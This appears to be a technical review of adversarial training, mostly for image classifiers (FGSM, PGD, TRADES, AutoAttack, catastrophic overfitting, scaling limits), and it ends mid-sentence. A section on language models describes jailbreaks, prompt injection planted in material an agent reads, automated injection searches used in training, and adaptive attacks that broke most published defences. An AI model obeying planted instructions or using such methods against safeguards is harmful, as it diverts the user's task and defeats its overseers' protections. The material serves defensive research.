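# Adversarial training in practice: why recipes differ and where they fail against unseen attacks

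## How adversarial training works and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine learning model harder to fool. Developers attack the model during training and train it to give the right response to the attacked inputs. The method was developed for image classifiers in 2013 and 2014. People have since tried it on game-playing programs, malware detectors, chatbots and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. It is still the dominant defence for image classifiers, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Its weakness is that a model can only train on attacks that its developers or their software have already found, and a real attacker can use a different one.

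### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or written to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to find changes to an image's pixels that made a network misclassify it, and on some datasets people could not see the difference. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training data. As a remedy, Szegedy and colleagues tried adding such images to the training data with the right labels and replacing them as the network changed, but optimising each image separately took too much computation to be practical at the time.

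In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the optimiser with a single step of arithmetic. A linear classifier shows why one step can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies three input numbers by the weights (2, −1, 3), adds the results, and answers "yes" if the sum is above zero. For the input (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.1 does best by lowering the numbers with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.0). The score becomes 0.4 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.1, and the answer changes to "no".

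The score fell by 0.6, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes (2 + 1 + 3). That sum grows with the number of inputs. In a 784-pixel picture with weights of the same average size, a change of 0.1 per pixel could move the score by 156.8. Of the eight ways to move all three numbers by exactly 0.1, only this one changes the answer from "yes", so random noise of the same size would usually leave the answer unchanged.

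In a neural network there are no fixed weights to read off in this way, but the gradient does the same job. It shows, for each pixel, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full allowed amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

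Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is far from the correct one. This step gives the exact worst possible change for a linear classifier and an approximation of it for a deep network.

Because the attack took little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could train a network on an even mix of clean and attacked handwritten digits, computing new attacks against the current network throughout training. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

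They also concluded, more broadly, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. The three-number example therefore shows how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain everything that goes wrong in a deep network.

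### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes to the input, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that inputs and labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. That amount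 is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed under a chosen measure of distance.

If the loss is small even for the worst change in $\mathcal{S}$, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ will fool the model, however an attacker finds it. This guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Developers also can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they search for a change that causes a high loss and hope it is close to the worst.

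Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs and shift each to a random starting point within the budget. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may end up at most 8 away from the original.
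2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget: pull any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back to the limit. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been seven moves.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting images, with the labels of the original photographs, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

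Seven moves of 2 could carry a value 14 away from where it started, so the projection has real work to do. In symbols, each move is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ moves, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection. The next batch then faces an attack on the updated network, so the attacks change as the network does.

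A weight update can correct the linear classifier's error on its worst allowed input, (0.2, 0.5, 0.0), which scored −0.1. Under the usual loss for such a classifier, the update adds some multiple of that attacked input to the weights. If the multiple is one half, the weights become (2.1, −0.75, 3) and the attacked input scores 0.045, so the classifier correctly answers "yes". The signs of the weights have not changed, so this is still the worst input within the budget, and the classifier is now right everywhere within 0.1 of the original input. Real training does this for many thousands of inputs at once, and an update that helps with one may hurt another.

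The worst input changes as the weights change, so it isn't obvious that training on it lowers the whole min-max loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, proves that it does when the function is smooth and the search finds the exact worst input. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss fall steadily.

### What the formula leaves open

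Two teams can both minimise this formula and end up with quite different models, because it leaves them five decisions.

Adversarial training requires a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, know and try to achieve. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, similarly sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The set $\mathcal{S}$ covers only what the attacker may change. Mądry and colleagues chose a per-pixel limit because earlier work had used it and it roughly tracks what people can see. They described broader notions of visual similarity as important future work.

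The next choice is the search method. The fast gradient sign method and PGD both try to find the same inner maximum, and some variants need less computation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for instance, uses "free" adversarial training, which uses a single gradient computation both to strengthen the attack and to update the weights.

The number of search steps is a separate choice, and each step adds computation. With seven steps of PGD, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps for CIFAR-10 and forty for handwritten digits. Too few steps can leave a network vulnerable. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained only on one-step attacks learned to recognise those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. But a strong search can also prevent a small network from learning, and some of theirs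 assigned every image to the same class.

Developers also choose how much clean data to keep. Goodfellow and colleagues used half clean and half attacked inputs, while Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with its attacked version. The mix matters because training on attacked inputs can lower a model's clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs it gets right.

Finally, the developer has to define the correct response to an attacked input. For images, this is usually the original image's label, on the assumption that a small change cannot turn a cat into a dog. The assumption fails if the attack budget is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

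### From pixels to text

Nearly all of these decisions are harder for language models. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.1. Rewording text slightly can also change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, which is one reason Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider gradient-based attacks on text still unreliable.

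The correct response also depends on the model and the attack. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), a classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, whereas a chatbot should avoid harmful output whatever prompt it receives. The paper focuses on jailbreaks, which are user prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Agents also face prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. The model should learn to finish that task rather than refuse, because otherwise an attacker could stop any task by planting a sentence.

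For jailbreaks, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write out the objective that the first such training of a language model used:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid \hat x^*) + \log\big(1-p_\theta(y \mid \hat x^*)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')} \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \Big\}$$

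This is the min-max formula in different notation. Each training item has a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $y$ and a safe response $\tilde y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a response. The inner maximum is in $\hat x^*$, the rewritten request that makes the harmful response most likely. The first bracket trains the model to give the safe response to that request and to make the harmful one improbable. The final term covers ordinary questions $x'$ with good answers $y'$, because otherwise a model could do well by refusing everything.

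Finding $\hat x^*$ takes the most compute, and developers do it in two main ways. Some search in actual text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt injection. It takes a user's instruction and accompanying data, and plants an unrelated instruction in the data. A second language model proposes eight rewordings of the planted instruction. The latest version of the model in training answers all eight, and a third model scores how far each answer obeyed the planted instruction. The best attempt goes into the next round, for thirty rounds and 240 injections per item. Training then moves the weights towards the answer the original model gave without the planted instruction, and away from the answer to the planted instruction. The run used 19,157 items, or about 4.6 million attempted injections, and took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters.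 Training a dedicated attacking model by reinforcement learning alongside the defender would take still more compute, and Chen and colleagues think it nearly infeasible outside the frontier labs.

The other way is to attack embeddings instead of text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which can be changed by small amounts. So developers run PGD on the embeddings, within a budget, as they would on pixels. This is far faster, but the attacked input no longer corresponds to any text a person could type, and it is not obvious why training on such inputs should help with real prompts. Fu and Wang offer a first theoretical answer. For a much simplified linear model, they prove a bound on the error under attack that shrinks as the training budget in embedding space grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions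 two hybrids, one that adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks and another that alters the model's internal states deeper in the network.

### Four senses of "unseen"

Developers like to report that their model withstands unseen attacks, and they mean several things by it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, noticed that earlier papers disagreed about the word and proposed a definition. Let $S$ be the threat model in training and $T$ the one the model meets later. The adversary is unforeseen if $T$ allows everything in $S$ and more besides. The shortfall between training and use then splits in two:

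$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f) = \underbrace{L_T(f)-L_S(f)}_{\text{wider threat model}} + \underbrace{L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)}_{\text{finite training data}}$$

$L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ are the average worst-case losses of a model $f$ under threat models $S$ and $T$, and $\hat L_S(f)$ is $L_S(f)$ measured only on the training examples. Hu and colleagues identify another source of error, a search during training that misses the worst case. Together, these errors account for three ways an attack can be new, and a fourth comes from the attacker's knowledge of the finished model.

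An attack can be new because it uses a stronger search within the same budget and finds harmful inputs that the training search missed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy (the share of inputs it still classified correctly under attack) of 50.0% against the seven-step attack it had trained on and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Dai and colleagues' definition of an unforeseen attack excludes this case, because the threat model is unchanged.

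An attack can also make a different kind of change, such as rotating an image, recolouring it or adding fog. These changes lie outside $\mathcal{S}$, so even a perfect solution of the min-max problem does not guarantee robustness to them. Even a small change can lie outside $\mathcal{S}$. The retrained linear classifier is safe against any attacker who moves each number by up to 0.1, but if an attacker leaves the first two numbers alone and lowers the third by 0.25, the score drops from 0.63 to −0.12. The total movement is less than the 0.3 that the original attack used.

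With text, the boundary of $\mathcal{S}$ is hard to draw, so it makes more sense to speak of a new technique or a new setting. Hu and colleagues report that models which refuse elaborate machine-made attacks can still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute this to training prompts that covered too few of the ways people might ask. Collecting more attacks may not fix this. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that automated red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) tends to settle on a few strategies, even when it is rewarded for successful attacks or varied wording. Technique coverage, the number of distinct ways of attacking in a set of examples, can therefore stay low as the number of examples grows. A new setting is a change in the model's job, as when a model trained on single questions with accompanying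 text has to work as an agent over many steps.

It is not always clear which of these a test measures. Chen and colleagues trained with one search program and tested with three others, whose attacks they accurately call unseen. But two of the three, like the training program, use a language model to keep rewriting injections based on earlier results, and a new program may find the same techniques as the old one. Success against such programs is better evidence of resistance to a stronger search than to a new technique.

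In the last sense, an unseen attack comes from an attacker who adapts to the trained model. This attacker can use any of the means above, with the advantage of choosing after the defence is in place.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without access to the defended model. It is easy to run and repeat, and it gives a fair estimate of what happens when attackers reuse old attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the defended model, either by knowing how the defence works or by learning from repeated attempts. The attacker does not need the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect everything inside the model, those who see only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the output.

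Static and adaptive tests can give very different results for the same model. Chen and colleagues tested a model trained with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence against prompt injection whose training examples came from a fixed template. In a static test, the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets what it wants, was 1.8%, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model. An adaptive search with up to 800 tries per case succeeded in 89.1% of cases. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked twelve published defences, some of which relied on training against attacks. Their success rate exceeded 90% on most of the defences, although most of the twelve had originally reported rates near zero.

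Part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 800 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true rate could be higher because a good attacker learns from each failure, or lower because some cases resist every attempt. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

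A low success rate for an adaptive attack is also convincing only if the attacker was good. For images, PGD and related attacks are reliable, need little compute and find flaws far better than any human can, but nothing comparable exists for text. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke the defences in every scenario, including all those where the static attack had failed.

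## Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes

Adversarial training has been tested longest, and in the most standardised way, on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square. The attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, or about 3% of the range, which is the same limit Mądry and colleagues used in training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks nearly a hundred classifiers on this task under the same attacks.

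An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean photographs correctly and none of the attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017 has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The present leader, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. A few entries from the years between show where the gain came from:

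| Training | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network, 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same network design, 2020 | external photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Same network design, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

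Much of the improvement came from data. The three middle rows with the same design differ by 13.5 points, mostly because of the added images, and the best entry that lists no added images is still at 58.09%. The synthetic images come from generative models trained to produce new pictures like those in CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues used seven synthetic images for every real photograph and spent more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations on training. By their method of estimation, training a language model with 7 billion parameters took about 4 × 10²² operations, so this classifier of small images took at least a fortieth as much computation.

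### Hidden gradients and a common test

Testers count an image as robust when their attacks fail on it, so a weak attack inflates the score. Some defences hide the gradient that PGD follows, which weakens the attack without making the network more robust.

This can happen by accident. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its score for the right class is 3 higher than its score for the wrong one. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class, here about 5%. Multiplying all the network's scores by ten changes none of its answers or adversarial examples, but it widens the gap to 30 and lowers the probability of the wrong class to less than one in a trillion. The gradient shrinks almost as much and can be lost to rounding errors. PGD may then fail to find the adversarial examples, and a tester who relied on it would wrongly conclude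 that the network had become robust.

Many published defences later failed under better attacks. RobustBench lists four from 2019 and 2020 with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% and robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences. According to RobustBench, there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness when the leaderboard started in 2020, and it was unclear which of their methods worked.

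Its standard test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack answered a checklist from the year before, which told researchers to adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different attacks and check that each had converged. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

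- Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss. The other divides the gap between the class scores by their spread, so multiplying every score by ten makes no difference.
- A third looks for the smallest change that takes the image across the boundary between two classes.
- The last, Square Attack, tries random square patches of change and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so hidden gradients don't stop it.

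RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, because tests adapted to each defence take a lot of time and are hard to standardise. It restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that only defeat gradient-based attacks.

A recent entry passed both safeguards at first. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a finished robust network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This seemed to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 76.36% to 78.21% under fifty-step PGD, and from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. But the operation is flat around the average, so it blocks gradients there. When the attack used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. The same correction eliminated the gains on another CIFAR-10 network and on the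 leading network for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. RobustBench now lists the CIFAR-100 network at 42.25% with the operation and 42.66% without it.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, though, AutoAttack seems close to the best that gradient-based attacks can do. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembled new combinations of attacks from a larger pool, tuned them on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. Under the leaderboard's standard per-pixel limits, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points more than the new combinations. When the limit was on the total distance an image moves, the new combinations lowered it by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. The pool contained only gradient-based attacks, so these results provide little evidence about defences that hide gradients.

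Ranking networks at a single budget can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for ten networks trained on ImageNet, which has much larger photographs, every network moved by at least two places in the ranking. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) questioned more broadly, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, whether scores on this task generalize well to practical applications. The leaderboard is better evidence of which training recipe resists this one threat model than of how networks will perform in those applications.

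### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss in 2019, called TRADES, which keeps clean and attacked images apart. They started from the observation that a network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but have a class boundary within the attacker's reach. TRADES has a term for each:

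$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network gives for image $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The attack in training therefore looks for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image, without using the label.

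The weight $\beta$ controls how much clean accuracy training trades for robustness. Suppose one two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.90 on a clean image and 0.60 on its attacked version, while a second gives 0.75 and 0.65. The first network has a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and the second has 0.29 and 0.02. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.22 and 0.30, so training favours the first network. With a weight of 5, they are 1.24 and 0.40, so it favours the second. A weight of zero gives the loss used in ordinary training, while at a very high weight a network can achieve a relatively low loss by giving every image the same probabilities. Bartoldson and colleagues used 5 for the leading model.

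On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, 9 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, and a clean accuracy of 84.92%, about 2 points below it. Much of the 9-point gain may come from training details unrelated to the new loss in TRADES.

### Small settings with large effects

One such detail is when to stop training. Training for too long usually does little harm to an ordinary classifier, but Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that it does harm adversarially trained ones. Robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. This is called robust overfitting. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that performed best.

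With early stopping, plain PGD training does about as well as TRADES. Rice and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench, although it is twice as wide as the TRADES network. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that most proposed improvements to adversarial training helped less than early stopping did.

Pang and colleagues compared the basic settings behind the published methods and found them highly inconsistent. One was weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, which most papers treat as a routine choice. A slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. TRADES, Rice and colleagues' network, another method from 2020 and Pang and colleagues' own tuned baseline all score between 53.08% and 54.39% on RobustBench. The effect of weight decay can be over five times that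 range, so a table of published results can't show which of these losses is better.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tries to remove the problem for fast training methods by rerunning more than twenty of them with the same networks and training settings and no added images. The results, which Pan (2026) reprints in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, include two rows for ordinary multi-step PGD training with the same attack and loss. Replacing the final weights with a running average of the weights during training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. Even under equal conditions, the ranking depends on the dataset. NuAT comes first among the published fast methods on CIFAR-10, with 50.10%, and last on CIFAR-100, with 14.41%.

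### The collapse of one-step training

Researchers developed the lower-compute methods because multi-step attacks require a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. An attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so it takes less computation than a full update. A one-step attack avoids most of the extra computation.

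Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training work better in 2020 by starting the step from a random point within the budget. Their network has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, within one percentage point of the larger network from Mądry and colleagues. They also identified a failure that researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. Partway through a training run that looks normal, the network loses almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks but still withstands the one-step attack used in training.

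Pan recorded this with the original one-step method. In one run, robust accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. In a repeat run with frequent snapshots, the worst of the fall took about 75 batches of images. Between two snapshots 100 batches apart, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack's direction also stopped matching the direction PGD would take, so the training attack became useless and the network was in effect learning from clean images. The network had learned to hide its gradients, although nobody had designed it to. Testing with a three-step attack would have missed the problem, since robust accuracy by that measure rose to 86%.

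Pan argues that the training loss barely changes when robustness collapses. He compared the collapsed weights with the running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to move the weights back.

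His proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. He added it to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and the average robust accuracy was 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% from multi-step training with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for multi-step training.

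With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, however, one run reset too late and ended at 7.94%. The reset also fails for the original one-step method, because the average drifts along with the weights. Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence, because Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that N-AAER, an earlier one-step method, stays within about a point of ten-step training on CIFAR-100, even with a budget of 32/255. In the common benchmark, the same method averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points between runs. Some of those runs must have ended with almost no robustness. One-step training can match multi-step training with about half the computation, but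 anyone who uses it should test the resulting model with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### How far scale can go

If added images and computing power raised robust accuracy from 58% to 74%, more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the result of larger ones. They trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of varying quality, from visibly poor to very close to real photographs. They then fitted

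$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where $L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. (The exponent $\beta$ has nothing to do with the TRADES weight.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both $B'$ and $E'$ fall as the synthetic images get better. They fitted the formula to four of the image sources, and it also predicted the results for two others well.

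The fit implied that networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous best network was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous best, which had 267 million parameters.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. They estimate that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. These estimates extrapolate about nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But robust accuracy improved slowly even within the range they measured, which is enough to rule out scale alone as a practical route.

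To find out why the curve flattens below 100%, the team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, classified the attacked versions. The three people's average accuracy was 25 points lower on these than on the clean originals. The team judged an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 of the images were invalid, some because they had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had changed, say, a dog into a recognisable cat.

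For about 7% of the test set, a budget of 8/255 is large enough to make the original label wrong, so even a perfect classifier would lose points on these images. Without the invalid images, the leading model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

On the full test set, the team estimates average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the limit in the scaling law. The match is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because the estimate assumes that people would get all the other 7,371 images right, and the participants were three of the researchers. The images were also made to fool a particular network rather than the participants, and an attack on a better network might produce more or fewer images that truly look like something else.

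Bartoldson and colleagues' model still holds the record and is listed first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Recent work has reduced the computation needed for training, as with Pan's method, or has tried to explain the remaining gap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* starts from random noise and adjusts it until a network is at least 90% confident that it shows a particular class. For an ordinary network, images classified as a cat can vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas natural photographs of a class vary in about 20, so almost any picture is close to one the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than natural images do. This is a correlation, and the causal argument covers only a simplified geometric model.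 Still, it suggests that the best networks on the leaderboard resist the attack without perceiving images as people do.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers rarely state how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The gap is 7.9 points for the 41 models that could be compared with a network of exactly the same architecture. These averages include old and failed defences, so they overstate the loss of accuracy from the best current recipes. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifiers of any kind reach 99.5%.

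Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, whatever the training method. Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each of which is noise with a tiny shift towards the correct class. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. The shift is then three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

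An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can turn every shift of 0.03 into a shift of −0.03, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but a classifier that relies on that feature alone is right only 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that as any classifier's clean accuracy on this task approaches 100%, its robust accuracy must approach zero. More data would not help, because the weak features are both informative and easy to reverse.

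The proof shows that the conflict exists in some tasks, but not whether it exists for photographs. In 2022, Pang and colleagues attributed the conflict to the definition of robustness. The usual objective trains a network to give the same output everywhere within the budget, but the true class probabilities should change a little as an image changes, so the objective penalises even a perfect classifier. They proposed a loss that a perfect classifier would minimise, and their network reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy with a million synthetic images.

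MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, combines the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier, and has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Added data also helps preserve clean accuracy. A robust network from 2023 that trained with 20 million synthetic images has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, which is 2.3 points below the 94.78% of RobustBench's ordinary network with the same architecture. This comparison favors adversarial training, because the ordinary network trained without added images.

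On CIFAR-10, most of the accuracy loss that early papers reported came from too little data and imperfect training, and any unavoidable loss must be small. The evidence from harder tasks is less favourable. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, Bunzel finds an average gap of 14.0 points between robust models and ordinary networks of the same architecture.

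## Image classifiers facing changes they were not trained on

RobustBench tests small changes to pixel colours, but an attacker can also rotate a picture, bend it, recolour it or cover part of it. Training on those small changes usually gives much less protection against these other attacks, and sometimes almost none.

### Rotations, warping and fog

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and it classified 71.0% of test images correctly under that attack. When they tried every small rotation and shift of each image, up to 30 degrees and three pixels, accuracy fell to about 9%, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83% of images correctly under those attacks but none under pixel changes.

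Networks also do poorly when an attack measures distance differently from the attacks used in training. Another common budget limits the sum of all the changes rather than the largest one, so an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily. Against attacks within this budget, the pixel-trained network's accuracy was about 19%, while a network trained on the budget reached 66.2%.

Training on one kind of change can make a network worse at resisting others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on five types of attack at six or seven strengths each, using a hundred classes of ImageNet at full resolution. Training on strong warping, which bends the image like a rubber sheet, made networks better at resisting strong warping but worse at resisting the other four types. The results depended heavily on the strength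 of the test attack, because a network can look robust to a weak version of a new attack but fail against a stronger one.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore designed a score that covers a range of strengths. They also added attacks that simulate fog, snow and patterned noise. The fog attack, for example, doesn't add fog at random. It uses gradients to adjust the settings of a program that draws fog until the network errs. OpenAI (2019), where part of the team worked, announced the score in a post with the same title as the paper. For a network $M$ and an attack $A$, it is

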